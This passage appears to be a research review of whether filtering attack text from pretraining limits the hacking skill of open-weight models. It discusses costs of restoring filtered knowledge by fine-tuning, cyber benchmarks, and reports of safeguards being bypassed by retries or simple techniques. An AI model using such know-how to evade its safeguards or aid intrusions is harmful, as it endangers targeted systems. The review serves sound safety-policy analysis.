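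*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) compares small open models, which succeeded at 8% to 16% of Linux privilege-escalation tasks in earlier work, with Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 83%. The researchers tried to improve local models without retraining them, through better prompts, access to reference material and steps that make a model review its own progress. The reviewing steps helped most. Local models had more trouble discovering a weakness than exploiting it.

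Practice on a narrow task can therefore make a small model as good at that task as a large model with general training. PrivEsc-LLM takes up 8 gigabytes and runs on one consumer graphics card, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes. PrivEsc-LLM also costs about 83 times less per success than Claude Opus 4.7, and succeeds more often when both are limited to five rounds (78.3% against 66.7%). Training it cost an estimated $121. But an attacker with access to a larger computer gains little from specialization on tasks like these, since a general open-weight model already solves nearly all of them.

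General models have also improved quickly at harder work. Normann and colleagues cite figures from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Language-model agents found most of the additional flaws.

### Deliberate attempts to maximize attack skill

The makers of the agents above wanted useful tools, whereas OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make an open model. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as good at hacking as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expert staff, OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

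The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and tested it on held-out professional-level ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. They also tried fine-tuning it on successful sessions from a stronger OpenAI model, and having it propose several commands at each step and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and the model stayed below OpenAI's o3. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

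The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Most of its failures came from poor general working habits, such as misjudging how long commands would take, calling tools incorrectly, or dropping a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work with tools, and Wallace and colleagues think this left little for security practice to add. The smaller models in the other studies probably had more of these general skills to learn, which would explain part of their larger gains.

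According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to add significantly to existing risks of severe harm. This supported the decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the training set was small and contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and that the scaffolding was simple. The result also applies to a 2025 model, and a newer open model with better working habits would start from a higher level, whether or not security training added anything.

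Wei and colleagues assumed a much poorer attacker, who has no outside help and less than $36 worth of computing time, or eight hours on a high-end graphics processor. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model that solved 58% of 36 held-out InterCode-CTF exercises in a single try. Within the budget, they raised that rate to above 81%.

Most of that gain required no retraining. The best method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again. Plain repetition and longer attempts also helped. But repetition works only if the attacker can reset the target, for example when studying a copy of a program on their own computer. A live website may lock the account or block the visitor after a few wrong guesses.

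Repeated attempts also have limited benefit on harder exercises. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful sessions. It then did better on other exercises from the same competition, although training for too long made its attempts more alike and repeated tries less useful. The gain was small, but it required no teacher, write-ups or additional security text.

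### What practice means for a text filter

A pretraining filter cannot remove practice exercises, each of which is a computer with a planted weakness and a program that checks for success. Anyone who has the model's weights can set up such exercises after its release. The filter also does not affect the ordinary computer skills that practice improves, such as running code before answering.

Several of the studies nevertheless relied on attack text. Cyber-Zero's sessions came from public write-ups, and Pentest-R1's first stage used published walkthroughs. Zhuo and colleagues had write-ups for only 150 of the 658 CTF-Dojo exercises, but found that adding them to the prompt raised the average number of exercises that models solved from 168 to 217.

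The cryptography training and the self-training by Wei and colleagues came closest to using practice alone, but the pretraining data for the starting models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder, presumably included a good deal of security text. None of the studies described here started from a model known to have been pretrained without such text. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, but mainly to remove hazardous biology, according to Wallace and colleagues.

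Filtering could still make practice harder, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Normann and colleagues began with a teacher's sessions for this reason, and Muzsai and colleagues avoided hard puzzles. A model trained on no text about a class of weakness might fail every exercise on it and learn nothing. An attacker could get around this by using sessions from an unfiltered open-weight model, as long as that model can solve the exercises. Those sessions would contain worked examples of the attacks, but 2,000 sessions were enough for PrivEsc-LLM, which is far less text than the specialized corpora contain.

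The Linux scenario that PrivEsc-LLM was not trained on gives the best hint of how missing knowledge affects an attack. The attacker has to get out of a container, an isolated compartment in which Docker runs software, and into the host computer. PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in two of ten runs. In every failed run it identified the opening but could not complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in all ten runs without special training. Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned too little about Docker in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do.

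If that is right, a filtered model that practises would learn the attacks its exercises cover and remain weak elsewhere. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one family of weakness and ten runs, and Gemma, which is nearly eight times larger, may simply be better at working through an unfamiliar problem. A direct test would give the same practice to two models that differ only in whether their developer had filtered out security text, then compare them on weaknesses neither had practised.

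## How cheaply can filtered knowledge be put back?

Researchers have run that kind of paired comparison for knowledge, but not for practice. They train models that differ only in whether a filter removed one subject from the pretraining data, then train them on that subject and measure how quickly the filtered models catch up. They call this retraining adversarial fine-tuning. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if undoing it takes a lot of this training.

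The experiments so far have been in biology and medicine, and their results differ widely. In one, filtered models still performed worse than an unfiltered model after training on 300 million tokens of expert-chosen papers. In another, training on 100,000 tokens was enough for filtered models to match an unfiltered one.

### Biology: 300 million tokens were not enough

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mid-training mixture with more science and worked questions. Each model has 6.9 billion weights. A single run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design, settings and number of training tokens.

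The team used a larger language model to compile the filter's list of terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled relevant to biological weapons, then discarded terms that were also common in ordinary biology. On a test set that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The "strong" filter dropped all flagged documents throughout training. The "weak" filter did the same in the main part of pretraining but used the classifier to readmit harmless documents in mid-training, which roughly halved the data lost at that stage.

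The team tested the result with WMDP-Bio, which has four-option questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to weapons research. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. The table gives scores in per cent, and guessing would score 25 on either biology test. MMLU is the general test of 57 subjects.

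| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance on the harder version and lowered them only slightly elsewhere. However, the unfiltered model did not score very high either, because the team had trained it only until it reached 50% on the original test. The filter therefore had only 11 to 18 points above chance to remove, and any later recovery also shows up within that range.

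For the attack, the team fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers from the collection the test questions were based on. Two passes over the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 weight updates, took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model.

The team also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it starts on the unwanted subject. A little fine-tuning on the papers brought that model back to the unfiltered level. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

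One other attack, which alters a model's internal activity as it answers instead of retraining it, did better against filtering. It raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the version where each answer is rated separately, so the team suspects that it helped the models guess better rather than restoring their knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the mid-training text. They had another model rewrite the papers, once with subtle errors and once with absurd ones. The falsehoods slowed the attack slightly at best, and often raised the models' scores before any attack. The team suspects that text that sounded like biology was enough to help the models exploit weaknesses in the test.

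Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the filtered and unfiltered models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They dispute that the missing text itself slowed the recovery, so the 300-million-token result is hard to treat as a guarantee.

In EleutherAI's summary, O'Brien and colleagues do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but hope it is enough against "data-scarce actors". Anyone able to run 100 fine-tuning updates can probably run several thousand, so they expect the obstacle to be data rather than computing power. The documents and tests in the WMDP collection cost more than $200,000 to make, and they guess that a comparable set of papers for fine-tuning might cost tens of thousands.

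### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did, keeps the rest of a page when only one sentence is medical. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. When they varied how strict each filter was, the token filter reduced biology knowledge less than the document filter did for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

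Rathi and Radford's main measure was loss, the size of the error a model makes when it predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. An unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train their 1.8-billion-weight model with medical tokens blanked out to reach the same loss on medical text. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

In this set-up, a model with twice as many weights also reads twice as much text, so computing grows with the square of the model's size. One seven-thousandth of the computing then corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 21 million weights:

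1.8 billion ÷ √7,000 ≈ 21 million

That is smaller than any model in the series, so the figure appears to be extrapolated. The exam results support the same conclusion without extrapolation. The filtered models scored near chance on an Indian medical entrance exam and on questions from the US licensing exam. The model with blanked-out tokens answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one.

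Restoring the knowledge takes far less compute than the factor of 7,000 would suggest, because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned about language, biology and the rest of the world. Rathi and Radford measured the restoration separately, by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until the loss matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a standard unlearning method, and undoing the blanking out of tokens took 13 times as many. Larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining, whichever method had removed the knowledge.

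When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small rise in errors weakened the filter considerably. A developer can compensate by removing far more text and training a larger model, but this somewhat reduces all of the model's abilities. They also note that a word like "virus" can need different treatment depending on whether the surrounding words place it in medicine or computer security.

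The token-filtered models could still be trained to refuse questions about the filtered subject, despite the worry that a model without that knowledge couldn't recognize when to refuse. After brief training to refuse medical questions, the model with blanked-out tokens refused new ones twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. After the same training, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

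### Medicine: 0.1 million tokens were enough

Glarou and Jaggi built on this work, again using medicine, with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. Their document filter removed the fifth of the training text that a classifier ranked as most medical, a cutoff that caught 99% of medical documents in a test. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers.

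DETER is a second defence used during pretraining. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the correct next token becomes more likely. After every 50 ordinary updates, DETER makes one in the opposite direction on a batch of the removed medical documents, so that the correct token becomes less likely. It keeps separate running records for the two kinds of update, because sharing them seriously damaged the model's knowledge of biology. The extra updates add about 2% to the computation.

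The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took to undo each defence. The unlearning method in the third row scrambles the internal activity that medical text produces in a finished model.

| Defence | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filter | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filter, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
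| Document filter with DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, training on 0.10 million tokens, or two or three weight updates, undid document filtering. Undoing DETER took 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many, and its advantage grew with model size. DETER also did more harm to biology performance. Its loss on biology exam answers was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Starting the reversed updates later in pretraining made the 521-million-weight model even more resistant, but harmed biology performance more.

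In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the token filter resisted the attack only about twice as long as the document filter, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply nearly nine times as long. Rathi and Radford's largest model was bigger, and the token filter's advantage mostly grows with size in Glarou and Jaggi's table, so the two results may be compatible. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on their two largest models well past the point of recovery. On medical exam questions, the DETER model scored below the document-filtered model throughout, but the token-filtered model ended about level with the document-filtered one.

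Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, or about 335 research papers at the average length in the biology attack. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every defence in their study failed within the attack budget. They pretrained each model only once, and do not claim that the trend continues in larger models or for hazardous subjects.

### Why the answers differ so much

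One attack needed about 3,000 times as many tokens as the other, probably mostly because the two teams measured different things. Medical papers contain much besides medical knowledge, such as standard phrases about patients and control groups, the layout of a results section and the format of references. A model that has rarely seen such papers can learn these conventions from a few examples. The 0.1 million tokens that undid the document filter amount to about sixteen papers, which is too few to teach a model medicine.

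Glarou and Jaggi's exam data support this explanation. They fine-tuned the 521-million-weight filtered model until it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed papers, then measured its loss on the correct answers to medical questions. That loss was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterwards, so learning to predict medical papers had not narrowed the gap on the questions. With DETER, the gap fell from 5.33 to 2.32, but it was still larger than with filtering alone.

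The fine-tuning also had little to recover. In the model with 1.03 billion weights, document filtering raised the loss on PubMed papers by only 0.21, so the filtered model typically gave the correct next token about four-fifths of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. DETER had raised the loss by about 8, so the attacker had much more to recover.

The choice of subject may explain why the filter left such a small gap. O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrow field whose facts appear mostly in specialist papers. Medicine is spread over the whole web, and Glarou and Jaggi's definition kept a lot of text on related subjects, including public health, psychology, pregnancy, animal medicine and biology, so the filtered model still trained on material close to medicine.

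Document filtering became slightly easier to undo as Glarou and Jaggi's models grew ninefold. If that trend continued to 6.9 billion weights, the biology models would be easier to restore than the medical ones, so their larger size does not explain the difference, at least not in a straightforward way.

The figures also measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens each model needed to catch up, using the training settings that they found made it catch up fastest. O'Brien and colleagues trained on a fixed number of tokens and found that a gap remained at the end. Their 300 million is a lower limit for the attack they ran, and they write that a different attack would probably do better.

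Scores on questions about specific facts are a better indication than loss on papers of whether a restored model could help a weapons maker or an intruder. The biology result is therefore the better guide of the two, although its questions are only multiple choice and the unfiltered model answered fewer than half of them correctly.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

To use the missing knowledge once, a user can paste it into the prompt instead of retraining the filtered model. Given the right abstract, the filtered biology models nearly matched the unfiltered one on questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this test assumes a perfect search, whereas a real search also returns misleading and conflicting pages.

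Circuit breaking helped here, although it had failed against fine-tuning. Filtered models with circuit breaking could not use the abstract even when it contained the answer, because the method interferes whenever a model starts to process the subject, wherever the information comes from. The two defences therefore make up for each other's weaknesses when an attacker uses only one kind of attack. Every combination of defences failed when the team both fine-tuned the models on the papers and gave them the abstracts.

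An abstract helps with only one question, though, and the user must know which abstract to look for. Security text often suits this use because a vulnerability record or a tool's manual page is short, public and easy to find by name. IBM's results on matching threat reports to techniques suggest that models can work well from such text without special training. Tasks that need knowledge from many places at once, or that require recognizing an unfamiliar weakness, are harder to support with a prompt.

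Rathi and Radford suggest that very capable models might learn a filtered subject from a few examples in the prompt. They think filtering would still be useful, because a model without the knowledge has to work through the subject step by step in writing, which a monitor can catch more easily. This advantage exists only when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because nobody monitors a downloaded model.

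### The same budgets in security

The makers of security-specialized models add knowledge much as these experiments do, but at full scale and starting from models already trained on plenty of security text. The next table compares the amount of text they added with the 300 million tokens used in the biology attack, and gives the estimated cost of training an 8-billion-weight model once on the added text.

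| Added text | Tokens | Multiple of the biology attack | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiST-8B | 0.98 billion | 3 | 30–130 | $150–600 |
| Primus | 2.8 billion | 9 | 90–360 | $400–1,600 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion | 17 | 170–660 | $750–3,000 |
| RedSage, web text only | 11.7 billion | 39 | 390–1,500 | $1,700–6,800 |

The lower estimates use the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining, which took 15,632 chip-hours for 550 billion tokens, adjusted for model size. The higher estimates use the speed of their fine-tuning attack, which took about four times as long per token, as small jobs often do. Both assume $4.50 an hour, the price implied by the attacker's budget that Wei and colleagues assumed. At that price, the biology attack cost about $150.

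The RedSage team used 32 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and Dream trained MiST on one machine with eight newer B200s. Training on RedSage's web text would take an estimated half a day to two days on 32 H100s, which are faster than A100s. A university department or a determined individual with a few thousand dollars can afford that. It would take between 2% and 10% of the computing that O'Brien and colleagues used to pretrain one model.

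These figures exclude salaries, failed runs, instruction training and the search for suitable text, which may well be the most expensive part. Dream ran a language model many times over its whole library, and the RedSage team ran a classifier over about 15 trillion tokens. But if a team publishes the text it found, as *RedSage* and Trend Micro did, others don't have to repeat the search. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the attacker's main obstacle, and as a general precaution they did not release the biology text they had filtered out. Much of the equivalent security text is already free to download.

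The multiples in the table overstate how much relevant text the security corpora contain. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used were all on the filtered subject and came with expert labels, while most of the text in the security corpora concerns computer security in general. The RedSage team labelled 37.8 million tokens as offensive, about a quarter of the roughly 150 million tokens in a single pass through the biology papers.

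How much a model has missed matters too. With its strictest definition of relevant text, the biology classifier flagged 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of mid-training documents. If those documents were of average length, the unfiltered model had read something like this much text on the subject:

(500 billion × 0.94%) + (50 billion × 2.02%) ≈ 5.7 billion tokens

The attack gave the filtered models only about 5% as much biology text as the unfiltered model had seen, so they unsurprisingly remained behind. RedSage's web text also amounts to roughly 5% of the security text that Qwen3 had probably seen. If a developer had removed all of that security text from Qwen3's training data, training on RedSage's corpus might therefore leave the model well short of an unfiltered one, even though the corpus is 39 times larger than the one used in the biology attack. Both percentages are rough,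 however, and text has more effect when a model is trained on it last and in concentrated form.

### Security text has not had this test

No published experiment appears to have filtered cybersecurity text out of pretraining and then measured how much fine-tuning restores the knowledge. The filtered biology models cannot substitute for such an experiment, because O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier with papers on offensive cybersecurity among the examples of text to keep, which made those examples more varied.

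The closest work removes security knowledge after pretraining. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes several unlearning methods applied to Google's Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, to remove the knowledge covered by the cybersecurity part of the WMDP collection. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that the knowledge would be easier to restore in an unlearned model than in a filtered one, so the unlearning work does not show what filtering could achieve.

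It does show a difficulty that any filtering experiment on security text would meet. The researchers read 128 questions from the cybersecurity test and judged that 20 of them concerned harmless knowledge, such as the command for compressing a file or for running a job in the background. The model scored 58% before unlearning. If a method removed all the dangerous knowledge and left the harmless part untouched, the score would be about 30%:

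(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%

A filter that pushed the score down to 25% would therefore have removed some everyday computing knowledge along with the attack knowledge. A programmer would notice the loss, and the model could relearn the missing commands from almost any technical text.

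## Does an open specialized model cancel out filtering in others?

Filtering attack knowledge out of a model makes it less useful to attackers, but if another developer has published a model that is as good at attacks as the unfiltered version, attackers can download that instead. Open security-specialized models look like such substitutes, so they could make filtering pointless. Whether they do depends on four quantities, which a short formula separates.

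### What filtering denies an attacker

Suppose a single score measures how much a model helps a particular attacker. Four scores then matter:

- U is what the model would score if its developer had not filtered it.
- F is what the filtered model scores as released.
- R is what the filtered model scores after the attacker has retrained it within a given budget.
- A is what the attacker's best alternative scores, whether that is a security-specialized model or another general-purpose one.

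The attacker picks the best of F, R and A, so the filter denies only the difference between that and U:

benefit of filtering = U − max(F, R, A)

If A is higher than U, the attacker would not have chosen this model anyway, and the benefit is zero.

The table applies the formula to invented scores. The unfiltered model scores 80, the filtered model scores 60, and retraining raises the filtered model's score to 65.

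| A | Attacker's best option | Attacker's score | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Retrain the filtered model | 65 | 15 |
| 70 | Use the alternative | 70 | 10 |
| 78 | Use the alternative | 78 | 2 |
| 85 | Use the alternative | 85 | 0 |

The filter works equally well in every row. A specialized model that scores 50 does not reduce the filter's benefit, however many people download it, because an attacker still gets a better result by retraining the filtered model. One that scores 78 removes nearly all of the benefit. Whether open specialized models cancel out filtering therefore depends mainly on how strong the attacker's best alternative is, rather than on whether such models exist.

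The formula simplifies in several ways. An attacker who can retrain the filtered model could also retrain the unfiltered one, so U should include the gains from retraining the unfiltered model on the same budget. Scores also differ by task. PrivEsc-LLM, a small model that Normann and colleagues trained only to take over Linux machines, comes close to much larger models at that task.

Attackers can also combine models. A filtered model that plans well and writes good code might get the facts it lacks from a weaker specialist, much as the filtered biology models could answer questions once the right abstract was in the prompt. The pair could do better than either model alone, in which case the formula would overstate the benefit of filtering. This is an inference from the biology results, and combining models would work only if the user knew what to ask the specialist.

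The formula also leaves out the harm filtering does to defenders. A two-point benefit may not justify a model that explains attacks badly to them.

### How good are the alternatives?

In late 2026, the open models that do best on attack tests are large general-purpose models from Chinese companies, chiefly Z.ai's GLM series and Moonshot AI's Kimi series. The base model behind the latest GLM versions has about 700 billion weights, compared with about eight billion for most of the specialized models described earlier.

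Testers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the number of months earlier that a closed model did equally well. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

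AISI used a set of 70 short tasks and a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The tasks range from ones that a data analyst with little security knowledge might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience. The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long task going.

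The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same Z.ai model with its own exercises and, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rated its attack skills level with those of a closed model released four months earlier. The research group Epoch AI combines several tests into an index. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scores as high on that index as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

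| Tester | Test | Open model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | Several tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
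| Barry | Index of several tests | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. They therefore seem to be somewhat further behind on attacks than on other work, at least on Epoch AI's two indexes.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in scores when the leading models improve quickly. CAISI used ExploitBench, a test built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, builds the most powerful exploit it can, and earns credit for each milestone it reaches, out of 16. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 earned 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in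 April 2026, earned 57.2%.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in the simulated company network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never reached the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws.

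GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and raised A again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months before. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the result as near parity. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it sells competing models and has argued for restricting such capabilities, but others broadly agree. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. When the security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*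 (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Closed models have since moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI turned off the safeguards that restrict the public versions. The result suggests that the lag has grown since the autumn, but AISI has published no score for an open-weight model on this network.

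### The formula with real scores

ExploitBench measures only one part of an attack, but it allows a rough calculation. In the joint test of July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, already free to download, scored 24%. Suppose Moonshot AI had filtered Kimi K3 so thoroughly that it scored zero and nobody could restore the missing knowledge. Attackers would still have had GLM-5.2, so the filter could have denied them at most:

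32 − 24 = 8 points

That benefit would have lasted about a month. Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's at the end of August. GLM-5.3 probably scores above 32% on the same test, because it is close to Mythos Preview. If so, the benefit fell to zero when its weights came out.

The case for filtering is different for the developer of the strongest closed model. In CAISI's July test, Mythos Preview led GLM-5.2 by almost 36 points, so filtering Mythos Preview could in principle have denied attackers a lot of capability. But Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, so a filter would mainly have protected against stolen weights or a user who got around the controls. It would also have lost most of its value within about five months, when GLM-5.3 approached the same level.

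On these figures, a filter delays attackers by roughly as long as the best open model lags behind the strongest closed models. AISI describes this lag as a period in which defenders with access to those closed models can prepare.

### A general model trained like a specialist

Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 blurs the distinction between general and specialized models. The model practised security tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

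eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai credits all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic practice environments. In about two months, then, a developer raised the attack skill of an open model substantially without any new pretraining.

In OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, similar practice added very little. Z.ai started from a base about six times larger and presumably had far more practice material. GLM-5.3 is a reason to distrust estimates of R from small budgets, since a company can get much more out of a finished base model than a lone attacker can. But Z.ai's results suggest it had no filtered knowledge to restore, so its success does not show that practice would have worked equally well on a filtered base.

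Z.ai does not market GLM-5.3 as a security model, but an open model can undercut other developers' filters even if nobody built it for penetration testers. The strongest open substitutes are now of this kind. Developers still release specialized models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for flaws. But if the makers of WhiteRabbitNeo, Foundation-Sec and RedSage had never published anything, A would probably be about the same today for an attacker who can run or rent the largest open models.

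### Do open-weight developers filter security text?

Future values of A depend on whether the companies that publish strong base models remove text about attacks from their pretraining data. Among the developers discussed so far, OpenAI has described its practice most clearly. It filtered the pretraining data of its gpt-oss models, but mainly to remove text about hazardous biology.

Z.ai said it had added systems for GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to a wire report by Baptista and Chen. These protections act on what people ask or how the model responds, not on what it learned. The screening and monitoring stop when someone runs the weights on their own computers.

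Test results give indirect evidence about filtering. In addition to its ExploitBench score, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises in CAISI's test. A model that had read almost nothing about attacks would be unlikely to do this, so Z.ai probably did not filter such text thoroughly. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B scored high on RedSage's offensive questions, so thorough filtering by Meta or Alibaba is also unlikely. These results do not rule out a light filter that removed, for example, finished exploits and left everything else.

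Refusals do little to lower A. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused during ten long ExploitBench tasks, where the model builds an exploit over many rounds and the prompts state no malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mostly ones about working out what a finished program does, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

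### Serious attackers and their base models

One argument against filtering is that determined attackers do not need published models. Kassianik and colleagues, who built Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, write that "serious threat actors" have the computing power and data to train custom models. They use this to justify an open model for defenders, but give no example of such an actor or custom model.

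Their claim covers both adapting an existing base model and pretraining one from scratch. Many criminals could afford to adapt a model, which costs at most a few thousand dollars at the prices estimated earlier. Pretraining costs much more. A rich criminal group could pay to pretrain a model like the biology models that O'Brien and colleagues built, but that model would be weaker than Llama 3.1 8B. Pretraining one that matches the strongest open models takes the resources of a large company or a state.

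Attackers below that level therefore rely on someone else's open base model, as do the makers of the specialists. This dependence is the main defense of filtering. Foundation-Sec-8B and RedSage both scored less than a point above their base models on RedSage's offensive questions, so they inherited almost all of the knowledge those questions test. Without an unfiltered base, a specialist would have to learn most of it from its own training corpus.

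If developers filtered their future base models, A would therefore rise more slowly than it does now. It would not fall, because nobody can withdraw Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or GLM-5.3. Suppose today's best open alternative scores 78 and the next generation would score 95 without filtering. If every developer of a strong base model filtered, and a retrained filtered model scored 80, the best model available to attackers would score 80 instead of 95, a benefit of 15 points. If a single developer published an unfiltered model that scored 93, the benefit would shrink to 2 points.

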